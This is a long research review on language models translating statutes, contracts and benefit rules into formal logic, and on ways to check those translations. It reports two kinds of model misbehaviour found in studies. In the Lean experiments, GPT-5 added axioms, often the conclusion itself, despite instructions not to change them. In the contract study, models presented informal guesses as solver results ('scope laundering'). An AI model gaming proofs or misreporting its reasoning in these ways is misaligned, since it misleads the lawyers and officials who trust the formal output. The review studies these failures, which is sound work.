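Students' most common mistake was swapping the two halves of a conditional, which made up 26% of the errors counted. Another 18% came from writing "if and only if" for a one-way conditional, and 12% from writing a one-way conditional for "if and only if". Errors with negation accounted for 9%. Students tended to keep the English word order. The reversal rate was 66% for sentences whose formula needs a different order from the English and 43% for the rest. With only twelve sentences in the comparison, this difference is barely significant.

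"Only if" was especially hard to translate. "a is a tetrahedron only if it is in front of b" means that a tetrahedron has to be in front of b, but other shapes may be there too. Of roughly 9,000 wrong answers to this sentence, 58% used "if and only if", compared with 12% of about 1,400 wrong answers to an almost identical sentence with "if … then".

The finding matters for regulations, which often use "only if", but it needs careful interpretation. Barker-Plummer and colleagues point out that everyday conditionals often carry a second meaning. "If you read this, I'll buy you lunch" suggests that there will be no lunch otherwise. A benefit rule with "if" often carries the same suggestion, so a translator who writes "if and only if" may mistranslate the sentence but state the law correctly. The added rule of refusal in the married couple's allowance module is an example. The student data cannot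 show how often this happens, because the sentences were about blocks and had no underlying law.

### Which mistakes language models make

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both models from 2025, 303 problems in English, each with a few premises and a conclusion that is true, false or uncertain given those premises. The models wrote axioms and a proof in Lean, and could try again if the code didn't compile. Between 87% and 99% of the single-pass outputs compiled. In earlier work they cite, models such as GPT-4 produced successful proofs only 10–15% of the time, so the errors that a compiler catches have become much rarer.

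The researchers suspected that a model under pressure to produce a proof might add whatever axioms the proof needed. The models rarely did this when they wrote everything in one pass and could answer "uncertain", and their definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. Even a prompt hinting that a literal translation might not be enough had only a small effect.

A two-step version did worse. The model first wrote the axioms and was then prompted for a proof, with instructions not to change the axioms. GPT-5 added axioms anyway, 107 times in 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these additions. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 were common-sense facts missing from the premises, 13 had no basis, and 12 created a contradiction, from which a solver can prove anything. On FOLIO, the larger of the two sets of problems, the share of GPT-5's definite answers that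 were right fell from 94% to 70%.

A program can easily find additions of this kind by comparing the axioms before and after. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered its axioms in the second step, but it made errors in the first, where no such comparison would reveal them. In one problem, the premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proper proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as winning the most medals at the last Olympics, which made the premise and the conclusion the same formula. Its reasoning even included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Claude Opus 4.5, which Kim and colleagues used to judge the translations, missed the error.

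GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully and could not derive the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain" because it did not count that axiom as legitimate. The expected answer was "true", so the benchmark gave the point to the model that had mistranslated the premise. Accuracy on final answers, which is what most studies in this field report, can therefore hide translation errors.

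Translations also varied between runs. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. Across three runs of the two-step version, GPT-5 gave the same answer to 72% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 94% when it worked in one pass.

A model translating a regulation has more chances to add something plausible that isn't in the text than one translating a logic problem with a handful of premises. In their work on contracts, Wang and colleagues found axioms for "survival obligations" (duties that continue after a contract ends) and assumptions about harm, neither of which had any basis in the source text. Many real contracts contain survival clauses, so a model trained on thousands of contracts may well add one, and a lawyer skimming the result may let it pass because it looks familiar.

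### Three wrong translations that passed review

Wiles asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English statements into a logic of obligations and permissions written in Wolfram Language. He ran the code, told the model when he thought it was wrong, and eventually accepted all four translations. While preparing his 2026 paper, he found that three of them were wrong.

One statement was that anyone who is not wearing a tie, or who is blond, ought to leave the room. The function meant to check this returned "true" for every person. That was correct for three of the four people in the tests, so most of the results looked right. The fourth, Alice, was wearing a tie and was not blond, but the first line of the output wrongly listed her as having to leave. A later question about a blond man without a tie also got the right answer, which made the code seem more reliable than it was.

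GPT-4 made a less excusable mistake with the statement that if a manager has to do something, the manager's secretary must write it in the diary. Its code checked whether the task was on a list but never whether the person was a manager. In a comment beside one of its own tests, the model had written that there should be no obligation because Dave is not a manager. The program imposed the obligation on Dave's secretary anyway, and neither Wiles nor the model caught the contradiction.

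To check that a satellite stays more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, GPT-4 looked up the live positions of real spacecraft, but it measured the distance along the Earth's surface. This ignores altitude, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would be measured as zero kilometres away.

The remaining translation of "every man is obliged to run" worked, but it treated anyone whose name went into the rule as a man. Wiles also found that the code never included time conditions unless he asked for them.

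Four statements judged by one person in one session are too few to estimate an error rate, and Wiles does not offer one. Models from late 2026 would probably avoid most of these particular mistakes. The study is better evidence about how well reviewers catch errors. Wiles knew the formal language well, ran the code and had every reason to look carefully, yet he missed three errors in four short translations, and a benefits agency might have thousands of rules to review.

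He also made a mistake of his own in a separate example about a robot guard dog. The rules gave the right results, but the tests failed because he had written them wrongly. Some errors get found sooner because a failed test gives someone a reason to look.

### Traffic rules

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on translating twenty traffic rules into Prolog. All twenty come from German court decisions about the solid white line on roads. The model received a list of sixty ready-made predicates, which made the task easier, and people judged each translation.

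When the prompt contained nineteen worked examples and the rule in ordinary English, GPT-4.1 got 12 of the 20 right. It got 11 right with rules in a more regular, controlled form of English. The best result, 15, came from a prompt without examples that told the model to work out who does what and under which conditions, describe the scene on the road, and only then write the logic.

Zin and colleagues' staged prompt corrected four rules that the ordinary prompt had got wrong, but got one wrong that the ordinary prompt had got right. A difference this small could easily be luck, so the results are too few to support their conclusion that structured prompting can substantially improve reliability.

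With the ordinary prompt, the model translated a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left as one for traffic doing both. Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking when the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. All three methods failed to connect the narrow lane to the ban. Rules that change over time also caused difficulty, and "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition with no end. The model usually translated an "unless" inside a single rule correctly, but when two rules conflicted, such as an emergency rule and an ordinary one, it did not consistently establish which takes precedence.

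GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, which would probably translate "or" correctly. The errors with time are partly due to Prolog, which has no built-in way to express that a duty lasts until something happens. A better model could write the extra code to express this if someone asked for it or the model detected that it was needed.

### Saying no to an "if"

Negating a whole conditional causes a subtler problem. In the simplest formal logic, P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so denying "if P then Q" is the same as asserting "P, and not Q". English speakers hardly ever mean that. For example, a benefits guide might state that it is not the case that a claim fails if it is late. Translated word for word, this becomes ¬(Late → Fails), which means that the claim is late and does not fail.

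Bianca Steffes and Diogo Sasdelli tested how well GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist, a translation tool built on GPT-4o, translated four short dialogues into formulas. Their paper appeared in the NLL2FR workshop's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025). In one prompt they simply asked for formulas, and in a longer one they told the models to check negated conditionals with special care.

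| Model | Correct with the short prompt | Correct with the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| LogicLinguist | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

In one dialogue, Bob asks whether Eve will be happy if he writes a poem. Alice says no, because Eve hates poems. The right formula is P → ¬Q, or "if Bob writes a poem, Eve will not be happy." With the short prompt, GPT-5 wrote ¬(P → Q), which has Alice claiming that Bob does write a poem. With the longer prompt, it wrote the right formula.

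No model solved the dialogue set in court. In it, a judge tells a defence lawyer that being at the scene of the crime does not imply guilt. The lawyer then gets the judge to agree that "if my client was at the crime scene, then he is guilty" is not the case, and concludes that the client must be innocent. Every model translated the judge's denial as ¬(P → Q), from which the client's innocence does follow. GPT-5 and LogicLinguist explained in words that the judge had not meant this, but still gave the wrong formula.

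These errors are partly due to the test, which asked for a translation into propositional logic. Steffes and Sasdelli give a formula that is true whatever the facts are as the correct answer, since the judge has not committed to anything about this client. That is defensible, but it omits the judge's actual point, that people can be at the scene of a crime without being guilty. Predicate logic can express this as ¬∀x ( AtScene(x) → Guilty(x) ), which has no consequences for the client in particular. Propositional logic has no quantifiers, so the test excluded this translation, which is the most natural one.

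Newer models handle at least one related task very well. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can follow a stated interpretation of "not". The interpretations differ when rules depend on each other's failure. Suppose two insurance policies each pay only if the other does not. Prolog loops endlessly when asked whether the first policy pays. Under a second convention the answer is yes, because the policy pays in one consistent outcome. Under a third it is no, because the policy does not pay in another. A fourth leaves the answer undefined.

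When the prompt named the convention, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly every time on 120 artificial sets of rules. The older o4-mini reached 95%. Three smaller open-weight models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the convention, so an agency that runs a small model on its own computers faces a higher risk of errors.

Bao and colleagues also ran the problems without naming a convention. The two strongest models then agreed on all 120 problems, because they had the same default. Two models that agree when translating a regulation may therefore share an assumption, and the regulation may require a different one. The test also supplied the rules in very regular English, so it measured how well models follow a convention and gives only indirect evidence of how well they would choose one for a statute.

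### The same errors in government software

Wrongly encoded rules caused serious harm long before language models could write code. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes the Colorado Benefits Management System, which began deciding claims for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits in 2004. Programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Some denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. Another required caseworkers to ask food stamp applicants whether they were beggars.

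These are invented axioms in the table's terms. Citron objects both to the individual mistakes and to the way they changed policy. An agency that wants a new income limit normally has to announce it and let the public comment. In Colorado, programmers made such changes without anyone having decided on them, and the people who lost their benefits had no rule to look up.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, departed from the law at one point, the calculation of income. Social security law based a person's payment on their income in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. If the average was more than the person had reported, and the person could not prove it wrong, the system raised a debt.

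Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. He then loses his job and lives on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. His annual income is $26,000, or an average of $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The program therefore calculates that he failed to report $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was unemployed, and issues a demand for repayment of money he was entitled to. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income hardly varies, and people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits.

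The error resembles a lost time limit, because the law attached income to a particular fortnight and the program did not. However, the error was already in the officials' specification, which the programmers implemented, so a test of the code against that specification would have passed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023 and found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", established that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Officials went ahead despite those doubts. A better translator, human or machine, would have helped only if it had worked from the statute and officials had acted on its objections.

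### The Georgetown experiments

Researchers at Georgetown University tested whether language models could help write this kind of software. Between June 2024 and February 2025, they ran four experiments on SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They tested GPT-4o and the free chatbots of the time, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports the results, which cover seven states.

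The first experiment asked the models about eligibility without giving them any documents. Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the answers. Digital Government Hub reports that answers scored 40% for completeness when the question covered all the criteria at once, and 62% when it covered one criterion at a time. In the second experiment, GPT-4o summarised official policy documents. Its statements were generally accurate, but it often left out information that an applicant would need, which in an axiom would be a dropped condition.

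The third came closest to autoformalisation. The researchers wrote a template of common rules by hand, and GPT-4o filled in the values for each state. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right. It got all the citizenship and work requirements right, probably because these vary much less from state to state. Supplying the documents fixed much of the problem with the limits. The template was essential because, when GPT-4o had to find the rules itself, its output changed with small differences in the wording of the prompt.

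In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs to decide eligibility. A simple prompt produced code that ran unreliably and gave wrong results. A detailed prompt listing faults to avoid produced code that ran better and was partly correct. When the model instead summarised the policy, turned the summary into an outline of the logic, and then turned the outline into code, the final program did not run.

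That last result fits what Kim and colleagues later found with GPT-5, which was less accurate in two steps than in a single pass. Splitting the work into stages lets a person inspect the output of each one. But anything an earlier stage leaves out is also missing from later ones, and in both experiments the later stage had no good way to restore it. The staged prompt for traffic rules avoided this problem by keeping all its stages in one response, where the model could still refer to the original rule.

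The Georgetown scores are now out of date. GPT-5's high compilation rates in Lean suggest that code that fails to run is a much smaller problem than it was in 2024. But writing a formal proof about a short problem is a different task from encoding a benefits program, so those rates do not show whether a newer model would encode a state's income limits correctly, or notice that a household with a disabled member has a different limit. The Georgetown team published its prompts and scores so that others can repeat the work, and it suggests using the test cases that many agencies already keep for their existing systems.

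## What the text leaves unsaid or open to interpretation

Even a translator who made none of these mistakes would still find rules that do not settle the case. A word may be vague, or a provision may rely on something nobody wrote down. Other rules leave a choice to an official or allow two readings. A translator who writes a definite axiom for such a rule adds to the law, and comparing the axiom with the text cannot show whether the addition is right.

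### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart later called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". He thought drafters could not remove it, because they cannot foresee every case. A drafter in 1958, for example, would not have considered electric scooters.

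Translating the rule itself is easy:

∀x ( Vehicle(x) → ForbiddenInPark(x) )

The difficulty is in defining Vehicle. The rule leaves open whether a scooter counts as one, but the program settles the question. If nobody has written an axiom about scooters, the closed-world assumption makes them non-vehicles and the program allows them in. If the translator adds scooters to the definition, the program bans them.

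Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, answered Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park with a harder case. Some residents want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was meant to stop them. A rule's purpose can therefore create doubt even when its words are clear, and any system that handles open texture by marking vague words can miss that doubt.

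Not every undefined term is open-textured. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that turns regulations into software tests. The system classed one New York Stock Exchange rule as untestable because the rule refers to the "core bond trading session" without giving the hours, which anyone can look up. Across 19 financial documents, it classed 77.6% of the requirements as suitable for automatic testing, so a good deal of this kind of regulation is fairly precise.

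Xue and colleagues supply the background knowledge that regulations leave unstated by asking three language models which concepts a field uses and keeping those that at least two propose. This vote removes concepts that only one model invented, but it will not remove an unfounded assumption that two models share.

### What contracts take for granted

Contracts depend heavily on unstated assumptions. For example, a promise to do some work is not normally a promise to break the law in doing so, but few contracts state this. Human readers assume this limit without noticing, but a solver can apply it only if it is written as an axiom.

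Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much readers add to what a contract says. They used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs text from 607 real non-disclosure agreements with claims and labels each claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral. The original labels reflect how people ordinarily interpret contracts. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by the solver's stricter standard of entailment, without letting annotators rely on legal knowledge or common business practice.

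Under this standard, 89 labels changed to neutral, 71 from entailment and 18 from contradiction. Another 20 changed in other ways. Based on the published totals, about a third of the claims originally labelled as entailed no longer were.

Some of the new labels seem too strict. One agreement covers all information disclosed in any way or form, but the annotators relabelled the claim that confidential information may include spoken information as neutral, because it supposedly requires the extra assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing something. Most lawyers would say that the ordinary meaning of the words already includes speech. The count of 89 therefore depends on how far the annotators relied on ordinary meaning.

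The annotators also found this distinction hard to make. Two of them agreed on 81% of labels, with a kappa of 0.627, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled them.

The paper reports 400 relabelled examples, but the totals for its three labels add up to 500, and the final dataset has 610. The researchers wrote close variants of some neutral claims so that the text does entail or contradict them, and 110 such variants would account for the increase from 500 to 610. The paper does not explain the difference between 400 and 500.

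Wang and colleagues then tested five models. In the simplest condition, a model received the annotation guidelines and chose a label. In another, it translated the contract text and the claim into logic and worked out the label from its own formulas. In the last condition, Z3 worked out the label from the formulas. The last column shows how often the code for Z3 was still unusable after three attempts at repair.

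| Model | Label chosen directly | Model reasons over the logic | Z3 decides | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every model scored higher when it reasoned over the logic itself than when Z3 did, by between 5 and 21 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from code that never ran, which appears to count as a wrong answer. Without those cases, GPT-OSS-120B's formulas gave the right label about 64% of the time with Z3, almost the same as the model's own 65%. Claude's result is also uncertain, because a separate breakdown of its errors with Z3 adds up to only 12%, which would mean 88% accuracy and put the solver ahead of the model.

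The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. It instructed them to write the assumptions behind legal contracts into their formulas, but any claim that needs such an assumption is labelled neutral. A model that followed the instruction well would sometimes "prove" a claim it was supposed to leave undecided.

Wang and colleagues describe three ways the models failed, and they call the most worrying one "scope laundering". The model labels a claim as entailed or contradicted by the contract, but Z3 returns neutral when given the same formulas. The model has reasoned informally but presented its answer as the result of a formal procedure. This happened in 15.3% of GPT-OSS-120B's outputs and 52.5% of Qwen's, although Qwen's figure falls to 28.6% without the invalid inputs. The informal answer may be right, but a lawyer who sees formulas beside it will reasonably assume that the formulas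 support it. Designers can prevent this by having ordinary code run the solver and copy its result into the answer.

"Implicit constraint blindness" is the reverse, where the model misses an entailment or contradiction that Z3 correctly finds in the formulas. For example, a formula stating that the agreement grants no rights also rules out a licence to make copies, even though it doesn't mention licences. This error was much rarer, ranging from 0.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.4% for Claude. The remaining failure is the unusable code in the table, which newer models should largely avoid, but better models will not settle which assumptions a reader of a contract is entitled to make.

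### A speed limit and 498 tickets

Some gaps exist because the law expects an official to use judgement. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this with what looks like one of the simplest laws there is. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covers the event where they presented the work, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

Four academics asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that issues speeding tickets. The data came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius during a commute of about an hour. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. Some were told to implement the letter of the law and others its intent. Another group received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

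The driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles per hour, and never by more than 10. For the same 66-minute drive, the letter-of-the-law group issued 498 tickets and the intent group issued one, as Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports. (Both figures are presumably averages, since everyone wrote a separate program.)

That contrast exaggerates the ambiguity, because the two groups were following different instructions. The range across individual programs is more informative. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, it ran from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Because the sensor recorded speed continuously, the programmers had to decide whether an unbroken stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. This question seldom arises for an officer with a speed gun, who takes one reading and writes one ticket.

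The programmers also had to choose how far over the limit a car could go before it counted as a violation. On hilly roads the car went over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it, and police usually ignore the first 5 to 10 miles per hour. Hartzog told Ars Technica that "there's law on the books and law on the street." A programmer has to anticipate the circumstances in which an officer could make allowances after seeing what happened.

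The students had no legal training. Traffic lawyers might well have agreed on what counts as a single offence, but they would have found it harder to agree on the tolerance, which is an enforcement practice with no fixed value.

Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues recommend that the responsible authority write a specification and test the software against it. This would make the tickets consistent, but it would also move a decision from the officer at the roadside to whoever writes the specification. The students overwhelmingly said no when the researchers asked if they would want their own systems to monitor their driving.

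### Readings that elect different people

A text can have several readings even when none of its words are vague. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) describes a case in the Italian law that distributes 245 proportional seats in the Chamber of Deputies among 27 constituencies. The law first fixes how many seats each party or coalition wins nationally. Each constituency then gives out its own seats, and those left over after whole-number division go to the parties with the largest remainders. A party that has already reached its national total drops out.

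The law does not specify how to coordinate these steps across constituencies. Suppose a party is one seat short of its national total and has a strong claim to a leftover seat in both Turin and Palermo. If the office deals with Turin first, the party's Turin candidate enters parliament and the party is no longer in the running for the Palermo seat. If the office starts with Palermo, the Palermo candidate gets in instead.

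Crafa had earlier identified three procedures that fit the text, and Coppola ran all three on the votes from the 2022 election. The first goes through the constituencies one by one. Reversing the order replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders gave 560 different results. The second, which officials use in practice, does not depend on the order. It elects four people who would not be elected under the first procedure run in the order of the official worksheets. The third leaves two seats empty because no rule in the text assigns them.

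Programming errors are very unlikely to explain these differences, because Coppola's code matched the official winner in 389 of the 391 seats it covered. Under the orders officials have documented, every party also keeps its national total. But Coppola calls a procedure admissible if it fits the wording, which is a weaker test than whether a court would accept it. A court might well accept only the established practice.

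When a provision has several readings, the natural approach is to encode all of them and look for cases where their results differ. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) automated this. Nine language models each formalised ten provisions of EU law as a tree of yes-or-no conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched equivalent conditions across the trees, and a solver listed every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Claude then turned a selection of these into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

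Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half were logically equivalent. Pairs that shared more conditions did not have noticeably fewer disagreements, so a reviewer who only checks that two versions contain the same conditions learns little about whether they will decide cases the same way.

In one story, software sold to police forces infers people's race from their faces. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans this kind of categorisation, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. Four models treated law enforcement as a separate exception, under which the software was legal. Four others also required the data to be lawfully acquired, under which it was prohibited. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about how this exception works.

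In another story, two models disagreed with a third about an unfair contract term because the third had mistakenly turned a rule about the burden of proof into an additional condition. The method finds both kinds of disagreement but doesn't distinguish them, so a lawyer still has to read the stories. It also misses any reading that none of the models produces. The models had only the text of each provision, and some disagreements would probably disappear if they also had the official guidance.

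### Who fills the gap

The oldest solution is to ask the user whether a vague term applies, as the British Nationality Act program did with "good character". This works well when the user has the authority to decide, as a caseworker does. It is much less useful to an applicant at home, because the program's verdict then depends on the applicant's own opinion about the point in dispute.

A system can instead look for an answer in earlier judgments. *Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) does this for Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, which allows an insolvency practitioner to undo transactions that harmed creditors. In its example, a director sells himself the company car a few months before the bankruptcy and sets the price against a loan he claims to have made to the company. The practitioner can undo the sale if it was voluntary, it harmed the creditors, and both sides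 knew or should have known that it would. For certain transactions in the year before a bankruptcy, the law presumes this knowledge unless someone rebuts it.

Boven and colleagues wrote the structure of the article by hand in Catala, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Even the date rule required a small interpretation, since there is no exact date one year before 29 February, and they chose 28 February. They left the open-textured parts (voluntariness, harm and knowledge) as yes-or-no inputs. A language model fills in each input using the facts of the case and similar judgments from a collection of 846. The search covers only judgments that rule on the requirement in question, and it adds decisions from other stages of the same litigation, because a higher court may have overturned a retrieved judgment.

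On ten real cases, the system reached the court's verdict six or seven times, depending on the model and the number of judgments retrieved. Retrieval made no clear difference. GPT-5.5, for example, got seven right whether it was given zero, five or ten judgments. Ten cases are too few to reveal a modest benefit. The system would probably do better on routine disputes, since most of the cases came from a journal that selects legally interesting ones.

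The models were good at judging whether a transaction was voluntary but poor at judging what people knew. In one case, the court took the debtor's knowledge as established because the other side had not sufficiently disputed it, which the models could hardly have inferred from the facts they received. Retrieved cases can also supply good arguments without settling the decision. In another case, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same earlier judgment for opposite conclusions about harm. Gemini applied it by analogy, while GPT-5.5 distinguished it, and the court agreed with GPT-5.5.

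The division of labour kept one error out of the verdict. Mistral's explanation placed a transaction from 2005 within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009, which would have triggered the presumption of knowledge. The Catala program compared the dates and did not apply the presumption. But nothing corrected the explanation, so a reader would have seen a false reason next to the verdict.

Wang and colleagues propose a narrower role for people. When the solver returns neutral, the system would search for the smallest set of extra assumptions, A, that would change the verdict and show it to a lawyer. Formally, A is the smallest set for which P ∧ A is satisfiable and P ∧ A ∧ ¬H is not, where P is the contract text and H the claim. For the claim about spoken information, the lawyer would be asked only whether speaking counts as a way of disclosing information, and could answer immediately.

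They have not tested the idea, and "smallest" needs a careful definition. The shortest assumption that makes a claim follow is usually the claim itself, which GPT-5 often added in the Lean experiments. A useful system would have to exclude such circular assumptions and draw on a good list of candidates, which a language model would probably have to write. Even so, one specific question is far easier to review than a whole rule base, and this seems the most promising of the proposals for contracts.

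### The case for leaving some law in words

Some critics think that these solutions treat the openness of ordinary language as a defect in law when it is a strength. Diver distinguishes legalism, in which people must simply follow rules as commands, from legality, in which they can also argue about what a rule should mean in their circumstances. On this view, open language helps law protect people because it lets a court apply an old rule to a situation that lawmakers never imagined, and gives the person affected grounds to argue.

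Code narrows the room for interpretation even when nobody intends it to. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that code is always more specific than the provision it implements, so developers embed their own interpretation. Code can have this effect without any official status. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate when it may not be. Someone who is wrongly told "not eligible" may never apply, and then no official or court will consider the case.

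Fuller's truck strengthens the objection. The usual compromise is to formalise the precise terms and leave the vague ones to people. This assumes that a translator can tell in advance which terms will cause trouble, but a translator would have classed "truck" as precise.

Supporters of formal law have long accepted some limits. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) proposes that logicians write legal texts, but only in areas where removing ambiguity is both possible and desirable. The Italian electoral law is a good candidate because the public gains nothing from uncertainty about who has won a seat. Running that law as code revealed how much uncertainty there was. The speed limit turned out to be less suitable than it looks.

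The critics' case is weaker when they compare software with an ideal hearing. Most benefit applicants deal with a form and a busy caseworker, who also interprets vague terms, often without recording how. A published axiom at least gives an applicant something definite to challenge. Diver accepts that some uses of code can strengthen legal protection, and a program that shows its interpretation and leaves the decision to an official could be one of them.

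The objection does hold against software whose decisions are final. Clear wording can also produce the wrong result, so a right to human review has to cover every case, even those where the program flagged no uncertainty. This right makes automation more expensive and still does little for people who accept the first answer they get.

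## Checking a formal rule against its source

Human review after a verdict helps only the people who ask for it, so an agency should try to find a wrong axiom before using it. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a paper on checking AI-written code and hardware designs, separates conformance from fidelity. Conformance is whether a program does what a formal rule requires, which a solver can often prove. Fidelity is whether the formal rule means the same as the original words. No procedure can prove fidelity, but one clear counterexample can disprove it. The four main ways to look for a counterexample are translating the rule back into English, running test cases, searching for contradictions and asking experts.

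### Translating there and back

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a five-step procedure for checking a rule without a correct translation to compare it with.

1. A language model translates the rule, x, into a formula, y₁.
2. In a separate call, without seeing x, the model translates y₁ back into English. Call the result x′.
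3. In a third call, the model translates x′ into a second formula, y₂.
4. Z3 looks for a situation in which y₁ and y₂ differ, by testing whether ¬(y₁ ↔ y₂) is satisfiable. UNSAT means that the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.
5. If the rule fails, a model reads all four texts and names the first step that lost some of the meaning. The system redoes that step and the ones after it, then returns to step 4. It makes up to three attempts.

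Every call uses the same fixed vocabulary, so the two formulas cannot differ merely because the model used different predicate names. Amrollahi and colleagues ran the procedure on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. To test whether passing the check was informative, they used a small, separate language model to compare x with x′. They counted a rule as having drifted if that model classified the two sentences as unrelated or contradictory.

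| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

In all four rows, rules that failed had drifted about 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, but some of the counts are very small. For Claude on traffic rules, three of the 22 rules that failed had drifted. Across the four rows, 57 of the 378 rules that passed had also drifted.

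One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing Z3's result. A detail was wrong in 1 of the 14 formulas that had passed and in 3 of the 11 that had failed, but none was badly wrong. So the other eight failures were false alarms, where the original axiom was fine and the error arose later in the round trip.

Redoing the second or third step can make the two formulas agree without changing the axiom. On the traffic rules, Claude traced the failure to the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses and to the third in 55%, so a good part of the rise in the pass rate from 44.7% to 85.3% came from repairing the check, not the rules. GPT-5.2 traced the failure to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, largely because the prompt told it to examine that step first. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations instead, the pass rates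 rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

A dropped condition is the more serious problem. For example, the model might lose "tenants" from the heating grant rule, "Tenants aged 66 or over qualify", in the first step.

- y₁: ∀x ( Aged66(x) → Grant(x) )
- x′: "Anyone aged 66 or over qualifies for the grant."
- y₂: ∀x ( Aged66(x) → Grant(x) )

The two formulas are identical, so Z3 returns UNSAT and the rule passes. A homeowner of 70 gets the grant.

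Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot, and I think it is wider than their wording suggests.

The second and third steps never receive the original rule, so they cannot restore a missing word. A better model would drop fewer conditions, but it would also reproduce a wrong formula more reliably in the round trip. The solver's comparison catches a first-step error only when the formula is so odd that the model misdescribes it or describes what the rule probably should have been. The link with drift probably exists because rules that are hard to translate in one direction are also hard to translate in the other. The 26 rules that no repair method could fix had nested conditions, exceptions, thresholds that depend on another value, or concepts missing from the vocabulary.

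A reader who compares the sentences x and x′ can see, without reading any logic, that "tenants" has mistakenly become "anyone". But the comparison covers one rule at a time, so it would miss a cap or an exception in another section.

### Tests with known answers

A test case checks a translation against an answer from outside it. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) use test cases to translate American tax forms and their instructions into Lean. Forms are easier to translate than statutes because officials have already turned the law into a calculation for each box. Each calculated box becomes a function, such as one that takes the smaller of a person's total tips and $25,000.

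A language model first writes all the functions from the instructions. The system then runs them on sample returns for which it has the correct value of every box. These returns come from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, with at most two per form. If a box is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that box, and the cycle repeats until every box matches or 20 rounds have passed. The finished program is then tested on TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 returns that accountants wrote independently.

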